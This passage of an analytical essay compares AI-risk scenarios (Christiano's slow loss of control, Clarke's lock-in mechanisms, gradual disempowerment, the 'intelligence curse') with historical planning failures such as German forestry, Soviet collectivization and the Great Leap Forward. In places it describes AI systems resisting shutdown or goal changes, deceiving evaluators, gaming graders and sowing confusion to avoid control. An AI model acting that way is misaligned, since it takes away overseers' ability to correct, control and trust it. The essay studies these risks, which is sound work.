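Christiano's post drew more than fifty comments on LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who now writes mostly about AI, asked whether Part I described a future catastrophe or just current events. He thought society was already bad at pursuing anything it couldn't measure in the short term, and that existing machine learning had made this much worse.

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of large-scale future suffering, agreed that organizations have always optimized what they can measure, but found the story less alarming. He reasoned that AI might therefore make the problem better or worse, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't necessarily favor measurable goals, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which mostly works by trying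 many things and doing more of what succeeds. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to solve Part I without special effort, by using capable AI systems to improve human reasoning.

AI risk researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording misled people. A Vox article had described Part I as a story of human irrelevance in which no machines seize power by force. Christiano answered that developers in Part I could probably build systems that avoid killing people, at least for a time. But he expected possibly catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before technological change became extremely fast. In his account, Part I describes the last moments when people could have done something, and "from the perspective of an onlooker that period could be pretty brief." If engineers were enclosing the sun in solar collectors by 2050, he said, it wasn't clear that anyone would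 care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

Shulman doubted that the partial loss of control in the story could last long. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's maximizing of clicks. People who could no longer do that would go on to lose nearly all control.

Christiano's clarification makes his story much less like that of the German forest. The forest's soil took longer than a forester's career to fail, while the decline Christiano describes might take a few years. That decline is gradual mainly in the sense that it has no obvious turning point.

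### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In December 2019 a LessWrong user published a critique of Part I with three objections, one of them drawn from the history of computing. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever foods the computer listed. The first list included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the options, and the next list included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. The critic thinks people usually try a new method on everything, soon find out where it doesn't work, and rarely do much harm in the process.

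The critic also asked where the evidence was, since companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019. The critic's remaining objection was that Christiano had no special reason to pick measurability, since machine learning at the time also needed huge datasets and was poor at learning causes. One could tell an equally worrying story in which the world gets much better at microeconomics, where data is plentiful, than at macroeconomics, where a country has at most a few hundred GDP figures.

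One reply said that Part I applies only when AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps over 90 percent, and that history offers no real precedent for this. It cited biased algorithms as early evidence of the problem, because nobody can measure fairness. It predicted that deep learning would overcome its other weaknesses and said that difficulty with unmeasurable goals was the most likely to remain. Another reply pointed out that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas the systems in the story act with some autonomy. As evidence, it quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy with fifty lines of code, but this is weak evidence because the EU and NATO still exist.

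The German forest would have been a better answer to the vinegar story than either reply. Dantzig's diet was visibly absurd before he ate any of it, while the problems with the spruce plantations took decades to appear. People do catch mistakes they can see immediately, but that is little evidence that they will catch slow ones. The forest example doesn't answer the other two objections. By 2026 there was plenty of evidence that language models game their graders, which partly answers the objection about evidence, but it concerns single systems in training rather than whole institutions.

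### Five ways to get stuck

Part I becomes an existential catastrophe only through lock-in, meaning that nobody can reverse the situation even if people come to want to. Christiano says little about why this would happen. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), based on about 70 hours of work on the question, suggests five mechanisms.

The first is a collective action problem. Companies and governments have short-term goals, and those that refuse to use AI to pursue them lose customers or elections to those that do. Clarke's example is a police chief whose department uses a racially biased algorithm to predict crime. The chief may know about the bias, but dropping the algorithm could raise reported crime and damage the chief's career. Shah replied in a comment that it isn't obvious that people who thought carefully about the long term would choose more crime, higher costs and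 human bias over less crime and a biased algorithm. Clarke conceded the point, but added that using such an algorithm now may entrench it or set a precedent for later, more dangerous ones.

The second is regulatory capture. People who profit from the proxies will lobby to keep them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. The third is genuine ambiguity about whether the world is doing well. People who think it is can cite excellent figures, because the AI systems are optimizing those figures, while people who disagree may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

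Clarke thinks these three would mostly delay a response, but that two others could make the situation permanent. One is dependency. Clarke expects that if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would modify the grid and try to discredit the study, but keep using electricity. AI might be even harder to give up, because once machines do most medical and legal work, there is little reason to keep paying for medical and law schools, so fewer people can take the work back.

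AI systems could also oppose being switched off or having their goals changed, because their scores would fall. How far they could go depends on how general they are. An AI police service that only has to minimize complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would gain nothing from a long campaign. A more general system could divide the public, undermine leading opponents or cut funding for research into better AI.

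Shah thought that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Christiano made a similar point in a later comment, calling misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. If they are right, bad measurement makes the harm permanent only if something can also resist correction, so Part I depends more on Part II than it first appears to.

### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

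Clarke looks for these mechanisms in three historical cases.

| Mechanism | Climate change | Agricultural revolution | Colonization of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Power companies that give up fossil fuels lose out to rivals | Farming groups outnumbered foragers and displaced them | Tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that had them |
| Regulatory capture | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 | | |
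| Genuine ambiguity | Scientists agreed on the human cause only in the 1990s | | Trade with the British made Māori better off at first |
| Dependency | | Foraging could no longer feed the larger population | |
| Opposition | | | The British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars |

The climate case supports the mechanisms of delay but not those of permanence, because its lasting damage comes from physics. The farming case relies on the argument that early farmers had worse lives than foragers, with more epidemics, harder labor and poorer food. Clarke acknowledges that the evidence about food is somewhat controversial.

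Clarke considers New Zealand a fairly close analogy, and Shah called it a surprisingly good fit. In 1769 Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over the country's future. At each step, many Māori had good reasons to cooperate. Guns and metal tools were valuable, early contact was mostly peaceful, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. But the tribes were collectively worse off for selling land. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British no longer needed Māori goodwill, they took more land by force.

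None of these three cases is a high-modernist plan. Nobody planned climate change or the spread of farming, and the settlers in New Zealand were pursuing their own interests. The closest parallel to Scott in this history is the colony's Native Land Court, which Clarke doesn't mention. From 1865 the court converted land that Māori held in common into titles with a few named owners, which made the land legible to the government and much easier for settlers to buy. Even this measurement wasn't a mistake, because it did what the people who wanted the land needed it to do.

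Like Scott's cases, Clarke's are weak evidence of how often lock-in happens, because Clarke chose cases that ended in it. Clarke suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms were present but lock-in didn't follow. The ozone layer is one candidate. Companies made money from the chemicals that were destroying it, the industry disputed the science for years, and no country could solve the problem alone. Governments still agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals and later phased out nearly all of them. But manufacturers could develop substitutes, so the world never depended on those chemicals the way it depends on electricity.

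Clarke expects AI to be worse than the precedents in some respects. Misinformation could prevent people from acting together just by scattering their attention, without convincing anyone of anything false. Farming and industry needed human workers at most stages, but an economy run by AI might need few people. Clarke is less sure about the effect of speed. If change is too fast, the first warning could be the disaster itself, but if it is too slow, people may ignore the warnings, as they have with climate change.

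### How bad the result would be

It's not clear how bad a locked-in Part I would be. Clarke's possibilities range from humans slowly dying out, much as insects do today, to humans living fairly worthwhile lives alongside AI systems that pursue decent proxies. Clarke thinks Christiano meant something in between, a world better than today's, but one where people have lost most of their say over the long-term future. To judge the severity, Clarke compares two existing institutions that pursue measurable goals.

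CompStat is a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and it influences officers' pay and promotion. In Clarke's account, it first made cities much safer. Then officers began to omit or misreport crimes, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders to keep their activity figures up. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real decline was about 40 percent. If both figures were right and there had originally been 100 crimes, there would now be 60, and police would be recording only 20 of them, leaving out two thirds.

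Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure to meet these targets left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. The only source for this account is a podcast. The 80 percent figure probably refers to the decline since about 1990, not to a single year. Murder is much harder to hide than theft, and murders in New York fell from over 2,200 in 1990 to 536 in 2010. Much of the improvement was therefore real, whatever officers did to the other numbers, though that doesn't prove CompStat caused it.

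The other comparison is to "publish or perish," the pressure on academics to produce papers. It lowers the value of some research, but academics still do important work and nobody has an obviously better system. Clarke guesses that its overall effect may be positive. Both examples suggest that an institution can pursue a bad proxy for decades and still do a fair amount of its job.

Clarke gives two reasons why AI might do worse than human institutions. Human institutions have checks and balances and some common sense, which AI systems may lack. Machine learning systems are also hard to interpret, whereas people can usually find out what is going on inside a human institution, as they eventually did with the tampering in CompStat.

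Shah disagreed with the second reason, arguing that replacing employees with AI one at a time shouldn't make an institution harder to understand, because researchers can inspect a neural network much more closely than a human brain. Replacing a whole institution with one system might make it harder to understand, but Shah expected AI to replace employees individually during the period when people could still prevent failure. Another commenter replied that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because people can ask the editor.

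Clarke mostly accepted Shah's correction but pointed out that AI workers needn't be organized like human ones. A human firm trains its junior staff for years before trusting them with big decisions, while a firm of AI systems could copy its best system. If competition favored a less familiar arrangement, outsiders might find it harder to understand. Shah agreed and called the case for expecting today's level of transparency "not a particularly strong argument."

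### What the planning failures would add

In Christiano's story, the harm stays hidden from the people who could stop it and becomes irreversible. Clarke's precedents provide only partial evidence for these two conditions. Scott's cases are of limited help, because most planning failures were obvious fairly soon, at least to the people living with them. Two well-known schemes outside Scott's main four show the range of cases more clearly: Britain's attempt to grow peanuts on some three million acres of Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, and the Great Leap Forward, China's campaign to collectivize farming and industrialize in a few years.

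| Scheme | When the harm showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| German spruce plantations | After decades | Some foresters changed methods, but spruce stayed common |
| Soviet collective farms | Within about two years | They lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Tanganyika peanuts, 1947 | Within about two years | Britain gave up in 1951 |
| Great Leap Forward, 1958 | Within about a year | The government began to retreat in late 1960 |
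| Tanzanian villages, 1973 | Within about two years | Many people left when they could |
| Brasília, 1960 | As soon as people moved in | Residents built around the plan, and the city is still the capital |

The Tanganyika groundnut scheme is the opposite of Christiano's story, in which measured results look good while people gradually lose control. The ground was too hard and the rain was unreliable, and the failure was easy to see because the planners had promised a crop that could be measured. Britain wrote off about £36 million and ended the scheme. Schemes that fail by their own measure usually don't last long when the people paying for them can vote.

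The forest is the best example of hidden harm, but the harm was not locked in. Once foresters recognized the damage, the only obstacles to planting differently were habit, cost and the decades that trees take to grow. Many kept planting spruce because it was still profitable.

Collectivization has the opposite combination. Both the peasants and the leadership in Moscow knew that peasants were starving. The collective farms lasted about sixty years because the state had the police and the army, and peasants couldn't refuse. This supports Clarke's fifth mechanism, opposition to anyone taking back control. It also suggests that rulers with enough force don't need to deceive people about how things are going.

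The Great Leap Forward comes closest to combining the two. Chinese officials competed to report bigger harvests, and in 1958 the government announced 375 million tons of grain, when the real figure was about 200 million. It took grain from villages as if the reports were true. For a while, the measure hid the harm from the leadership, though not from villagers, much as Christiano's police force hides crime. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the problems, and he soon lost his post. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. The government still reversed the policy within a few years, because the false reports could not make up for the missing grain.

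So someone who uses planning failures to support Part I has to take the hidden harm mostly from one case and the irreversibility from another. The argument can still be fair, but it needs a reason to expect both together. Christiano's reason is that, because the figures look good, people have time to become dependent on the AI systems before they realize what is wrong. Scott's cases don't confirm this, but they aren't strong evidence against it either.

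Competition between countries also has different effects in the two kinds of story. Soviet farming compared badly with American farming, and in the long run this embarrassed the planners and weakened the state. In Part I, countries that try to stop fall behind. If Christiano is right, competition, a major force that helped end planning failures, would help prolong the failure he describes. This depends on whether the measures countries compete on, such as wealth and military strength, stay accurate after other measures no longer track what they were meant to.

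### From slow drift to a possible takeover

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano still expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails" if alignment failed. He compared living in that world to being very rich on paper and giving instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens, and you can't find out why or whom to hold responsible. He also thought it would be hard to take work back from AI systems, which he imagined as ten bad employees for every human being. Nobody else could do the work as efficiently, and people might not be sure things were going badly until the systems doing nearly all of it could stop them from taking it back.

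He expects the drift to be gentle because he doesn't think people will resist much. If they did, it could look more like violent conflict, since by default AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered. Soviet peasants did resist state planning, and the state crushed them. The drift could turn similarly violent as soon as people tried to reverse it.

Later writers have kept parts of the story. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* models both halves mathematically. In its model, people become less able to measure whether they are getting what they want as AI systems grow more complex, and the systems eventually stop cooperating with efforts to improve oversight. Writers on gradual disempowerment, a literature that began in 2025, argue that people could lose control slowly even if each AI system did what its designers intended. In the Institute for Security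 and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the institute's report on loss of control, says that human oversight is already eroding, with examples of research models that deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown. These sound more like early signs of Part II than of Part I, because a system that avoids shutdown is resisting people, not just giving them the wrong numbers.

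Christiano now stresses a much faster loss of control. In September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," mainly because AI may soon automate AI research, which he thinks could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. In November, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

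This is a change of emphasis rather than a retraction. In the 2019 post, Christiano had already said that if AI progress was fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype of a sudden takeover. But a decline that takes months leaves less time for anything like the forest's slow failure.

In Part I, which Christiano wrote in 2019, people couldn't agree on what was happening because the measures looked good and the trouble resembled ordinary politics. In his recent Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Gibbs (2026) describes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, an AI system trying to avoid control creates similar confusion on purpose. It could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other, much as rivalry between tribes helped the British in New Zealand. The families in Tanzania's planned villages could tell who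 had moved them, but Christiano said that if a government tried to shut such a system down, a person on the street couldn't tell whether AI was causing the problem or whether the government or technology companies were abusing it.

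## Gradual disempowerment and the state's need for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system deceiving or attacking them. AI would improve gradually, and companies, governments and audiences would choose it over people because it was cheaper or did the job better. Christiano's 2019 story is a forerunner of this argument, although in his account the trouble starts with bad measurements rather than with institutions no longer needing people.

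Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Scott or discuss any of his planning cases. But their view of history suggests that the failures he describes had a limit that AI could remove. Readers who connect the paper with Scott's work usually draw almost the opposite lesson, treating those failures as early examples of what AI might do.

### Six claims

The argument runs as follows.

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
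2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being necessary, because the systems can't run without human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
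5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse. For example, a rich industry can buy political influence and use it to get richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence they get from being necessary, since nobody has ever seen a society where people lacked that influence.

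The first claim gets the least support. According to a footnote, "fairly well" doesn't mean justly or ethically, but even this weaker claim is disputable. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority disagrees with economic elites, the majority generally loses. American employers needed workers throughout those years. Being necessary may therefore give people less political influence than the argument assumes, although it could still protect them from much worse treatment.

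The paper applies the argument to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose their say as consumers over what companies make. In culture, AI would produce much of what people read and watch, and whether an idea spreads would depend less on whether it suits people.

Two historical examples concern how power in one system changes another. Tobacco companies used their profits to gain political influence through lobbying, and outside powers overwhelmed Indigenous cultures in North America. Within that second history, the fur trade fits especially well with the claim that being needed gives people bargaining power. As long as European traders and armies relied on Indigenous hunters and allies, they had to bargain with them. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer needed allies around the Great Lakes, and within a few decades it had taken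 most of the land there. The British treated Māori similarly once they no longer needed Māori goodwill.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Kulveit and colleagues give states particular attention because a state can use force against people who object. A government funded by taxes needs people who earn money, which gives it a reason to educate them and put up with some of their demands. The paper refers to the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects to pay for wars, and that representative institutions grew partly out of this bargaining.

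A rough calculation shows how a government's financial incentive to fund schooling could disappear. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $1,000 and adds $4,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $1,200, a gain of $200. If competition from AI cuts the increase in earnings to $2,000, the government gets back only $600. It then loses money on the schooling, even though the schooling still produces twice what it costs. A government concerned only with its own revenue would stop paying for it, though one that listens to voters might continue.

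Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning, and *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, centers on the comparison. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in investing in people, as some oil states have. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share toward the Saudi figure as a sign that the curse had begun.

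However, oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had fought against a long rebellion in Dhofar province, so he had good reason to buy support.

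Norway did better still. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at over $300,000 per person, but Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil generally harms politics. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, a benefit, or an effect only under certain conditions.

The Gulf states complicate the argument in another way. In Qatar, foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work and have almost no political influence, while citizens enjoy generous public benefits. If institutions mainly served the people whose labor they needed, foreigners would be the ones with influence and benefits, so citizenship evidently matters a lot. But Qatar's rulers still rely on citizens to staff the government and to accept the ruling family. AI might take over those roles too, which weakens the optimistic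 argument that everyone could live like a Qatari citizen, with AI in place of the foreign workers.

States also depend on people in a second way: they need police and soldiers to carry out orders, and sometimes those people refuse. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not open fire. The East German leadership lost power within weeks. A government with automated surveillance and weapons wouldn't need police and soldiers who were willing to act against a crowd.

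Law is the third. People now write, interpret and enforce laws, so laws can't be too complicated for people to apply. AI could draft and administer far more complicated ones, and citizens might then be unable to tell what the law required or how to challenge a decision. Elections could continue while voters understood less and less of what they were voting on. The paper's proposals include keeping law comprehensible to people.

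### What held the planners back

Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have seized property, taken away rights and driven people to genocide. But they point out that those institutions were "reliant on humans," which left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. If so, collectivization shows how bad a state can get even while it depends on people.

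Scott wrote a lot about how people use such limits. Rinehart (2024) points out in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* that Scott's main research was on how people in Southeast Asia resisted authority, and that *Seeing Like a State* grew out of it. In Cato Unbound, Scott writes that local elites deliberately kept their societies hard for officials to understand. Officials who didn't know how much a district could provide might demand too much and cause people to flee or revolt, or demand less than they could have collected.

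Soviet peasants forced the government to retreat at least once. They rioted in thousands of places in early 1930, and in March Stalin published an article blaming local officials for going too fast. Over half of peasant households had joined collective farms by then, and by the summer more than half of those had left. The government resumed collectivization later that year and succeeded. Even so, it let families on the collective farms keep small private plots, and for decades these produced a large share of the country's meat, milk and potatoes from a few percent of its farmland.

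Chinese villagers hid grain from collectors during the Great Leap Forward. In 1978, eighteen households in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land and agreed to farm it separately. Their harvest rose sharply, and officials who learned of it let them carry on. The government learned from the villagers' disobedience that household farming was a better policy, and within about five years nearly all of rural China was farming that way.

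Informal work can also give people leverage. In his book, Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by following every traffic regulation exactly, which brought the streets to a halt. The regulations only worked because drivers normally used their own judgment, so drivers could legally stop traffic by withholding it.

Tanzanian farmers also had the advantage of being able to feed themselves. The government needed their crops for export and for its cities, while they could get by without much from the government. The political scientist Göran Hydén described this advantage in 1980 and called them an "uncaptured" peasantry.

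These checks were slow and often failed. The Soviet Union needed its peasants and still took the grain that would have kept millions of them alive. When Moscow released some food and seed in the spring of 1933, local officials gave it first to those who could work in the fields. The famine illustrates how little protection people get from being needed by a brutal government. The state had a reason to keep enough workers alive for the next harvest, but no reason to care about people too old to work.

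The German forest fits the contrast least well. Its revenue came from trees, and the foresters could hire the labor they needed, so the treasury could largely ignore villagers who wanted fodder. The villagers kept taking wood, and by the 1830s forest offenses made up most prosecutions in Prussia. This was a nuisance to the foresters, but the villagers couldn't stop the planting by withdrawing their cooperation. In that respect, they were already in something like the position Kulveit and colleagues fear for everybody.

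### If machines do the work

Each of these checks depended on something that AI might supply or take away.

| What people did | Why it put pressure on the state | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Moved away | The state lost workers and taxes | Machines earn the revenue |
| Hid grain | Officials couldn't see into every barn | Sensors and records cover more, and people produce less that is worth hiding |
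| Withheld effort or judgment | The official plan didn't work without it | The state can get the work done without them |
| Refused to shoot | Rulers had no other force | Rulers can use automated weapons |
| Fed themselves | The state couldn't starve them into line | People may depend on AI-run farms and deliveries |

The state's dependence on people once protected them from it. In an AI economy, the dependence would run almost entirely the other way. A Tanzanian farmer who left a planned village could still grow food, but a laid-off accountant in a city can't, and would rely on whoever controlled the AI economy for everything from groceries to heating.

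Hiding from the state would also be harder. Drago and Laine use sociologist Michael Mann's term "infrastructural power" for a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions everywhere. Historical states had little of it. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Mann's remark that once you were "out of sight of the Red Queen," she had trouble getting to you. Industrial states can reach much further, and Drago and Laine expect states with advanced AI to reach further still.

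People would still have votes, legal rights and property, including shares in AI companies, and officials might respect these out of habit or conviction. Automation would also take time, and a state that had replaced its clerks but not its electricians would still need the electricians' cooperation. AI systems might refuse to fire on a crowd if their developers had trained them to refuse. But that safeguard would depend on whoever trained them, whereas the soldiers at Leipzig had consciences that the government hadn't designed.

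Whether these are enough depends largely on how well rights hold up when nobody powerful gains from respecting them. Pensioners are an encouraging example, because rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they do little paid work. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire one day. No country has tried to maintain rights for a whole population that its economy and army did not need.

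### Drift without a planner

The main difference between this argument and Scott's is that high modernism has a planner. Lúcio Costa drew Brasília before anyone built it, and Nyerere decided that Tanzanians would live in villages. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, as in Christiano's story, nobody intends the outcome. An insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because a rival has done so. Its former employees pay less tax, so the government looks to AI companies for revenue and listens to them more. The company, the rival and the government have all acted sensibly given their circumstances.

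Scott ends his book with a few rules for planners, including to take small steps and to prefer steps they can undo. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if planners followed both rules. Replacing one claims department is a small step, and the company could hire the staff back next year. After ten years of such steps, the dependency that Clarke describes would have set in, although no step looked irreversible.

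A planner can also change course. Stalin slowed collectivization with a newspaper article, and the Chinese leadership called off the Great Leap Forward. They acted late, after terrible harm, but a few people had the power to stop. In gradual disempowerment, thousands of firms and governments are each reacting to the others, so no single decision reverses the process, and whoever pulls back first loses ground to the rest.

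In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, to argue that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves because they have to survive competition with other states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so they favored a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Nobody planned either change. For the past two centuries, having an educated and fairly free population has helped states compete. If a country whose people had few rights but which had a great deal of AI became the stronger competitor, other countries might feel they had to follow its example.

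So competition, which Hayek and many of Scott's readers regard as the alternative to planning, causes the problem here. Someone who concludes from Scott that central authority is the danger could end up opposing the international agreements that might slow disempowerment. The two accounts agree more about the harm, since in both, people lose the means to make an institution respond to them. But the Tanzanian villagers faced officials they could name and, in principle, vote out or overthrow.

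The analogy would be closer if a single company or government got far enough ahead to run everything itself, because there would then be a planner. Drago and Laine think this is less likely than a world with several powerful actors, but extremely dangerous.

### Central planning in the later literature

Scott does appear in writing about the possibility of a single controller. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, say that the most ambitious AI labs want to build a "singleton," one system or committee with total control over the world. Their main objection follows Hayek. To gather what people know, a central AI would need a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person, and perhaps a probe in every brain. A dictator could also easily seize such a system, a danger they call "Stalin risk."

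Drago and Laine claim that people have always resisted central planners who tried to make them legible and watch them, because they recognized that they would lose power. In a footnote, they cite Scott's *Seeing Like a State* and *The Art of Not Being Governed*, his 2009 history of people who escaped from states into the hills of Southeast Asia. They conclude that centralization will be easier to fight than many people believe.

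The second book is awkward support for that conclusion, because Scott says in it that his argument makes little sense for the period after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft, telephones and information technology let states reach the hills. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase that reach, and they argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors could spot nearly every major threat to their rule. The two positions are compatible only if resistance can prevent a central AI from running society well but cannot remove it. Drago and Laine more or less say this in another footnote, where they note that many governments rule a territory while badly mismanaging it.

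The chapters of *The Intelligence Curse* on rentier states and the social contract base their argument on oil states and military history, and mention planning only in passing. Drago and Laine hope that AI might help people coordinate without "the standard failures of central planning," but they don't expect this to happen before AI starts replacing workers.

In an article for the IMF (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, the Soviet electronics center. Zelenograd had plenty of scientific talent, but officials in Moscow controlled its research, while American engineers moved between start-ups and tried many ideas at once. Soviet planners could run standardized operations but did badly when the technology was uncertain. Frey thinks this matters now that AI has revived the question of central control. He warns that planners with AI may still be bad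 at innovation, but this has little bearing on whether ordinary people would keep any influence.

Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, applies Scott's work to AI but questions whether the comparison is too kind. Scott wrote about schemes meant to improve the human condition, whereas Horning thinks the real purpose of AI development is to keep capitalism viable. If Horning is right, AI development lacks even the good intentions of high modernism. Scott's cases, which show how often such intentions have gone wrong, would then apply mainly to people who sincerely believe in AI's benefits.

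These writers cite planning failures to argue that a central AI would work badly or meet resistance. None of them uses such a failure as evidence for gradual disempowerment, which, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, doesn't require a central AI.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out politics. Jedlička also criticizes a related 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Both scenarios include plenty of feedback, but it always makes things worse, and people lose their jobs and influence without resisting. Jedlička finds this implausible because people interpret what is being done to them, organize, and fight back.

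Jedlička's main precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm laborers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than hand-loom weavers were. He imagines a political conflict between "AI-loyalists," whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost out to it.

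Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could change history before advanced AI exists. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, people who expect machines to take over might force governments to stop or redirect the technology. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity." It would make some predictions of disempowerment self-defeating, perhaps including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, who published it partly so that people would act on it.

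This bears on Scott's fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist. Rich democracies in the 2020s have unions, courts, newspapers and opposition parties, so by Scott's list they should be able to prevent the worst. Jedlička's critique is in effect that the fourth condition isn't met. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that it doesn't have to be met at the start, because AI would weaken civil society along the way, for example by leaving unions unable to strike once all their members have lost their jobs.

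The disagreement is then largely about timing. Suppose anger is proportional to the share of work that machines do, people's leverage is proportional to the share that people still do, and the pressure on governments is the product of the two. When machines do a tenth of the work, the pressure is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when they do half, and falls back to 0.09 when they do nine tenths. The real curve could have a different shape, but the example shows how Jedlička could be right about the middle of the transition and Kulveit and colleagues about the end. It also suggests that resistance has to achieve something lasting while people still have leverage.

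The writers' strike fits this pattern. The studios needed scripts, so after nearly five months they agreed to limits on how they could use AI. The Luddites had less to bargain with. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the mills kept their machines. The Swing rioters did somewhat better. Farmers in some counties were slow to bring threshing machines back, although the courts transported hundreds of rioters to Australia. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived.

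Drago and Laine had already given three reasons for doubting that revolt would save people in an autocracy. The ruler's incentives stay the same, so any concession is only a response to pressure. A regime that buys off its people can go back to repressing them later. And AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless. The first two reasons apply to any autocracy, and Oman's fall in child deaths shows how much good a concession can do while it lasts. The third is the strongest, but it depends on the government already having the drones and no longer needing people to run them. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues also rely on an AI-enhanced security apparatus to prevent revolution, without examining how the conflict would go before it was complete.

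Competition between countries is also a problem for Jedlička's argument. A movement that stops AI in one country doesn't stop it elsewhere, and that country may fall behind. He expects countries to diverge, and thinks the European Union might absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global. But if military or economic strength came to depend on AI, the countries that resisted most successfully would be under the most pressure to give in.

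Jedlička doesn't rule the scenario out. He warns against survivorship bias, because societies that corrected past mistakes may have been lucky, and he accepts that crushing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. In a footnote he adds that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict such unrest, or even start it.

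## Local knowledge and systems that learn from data

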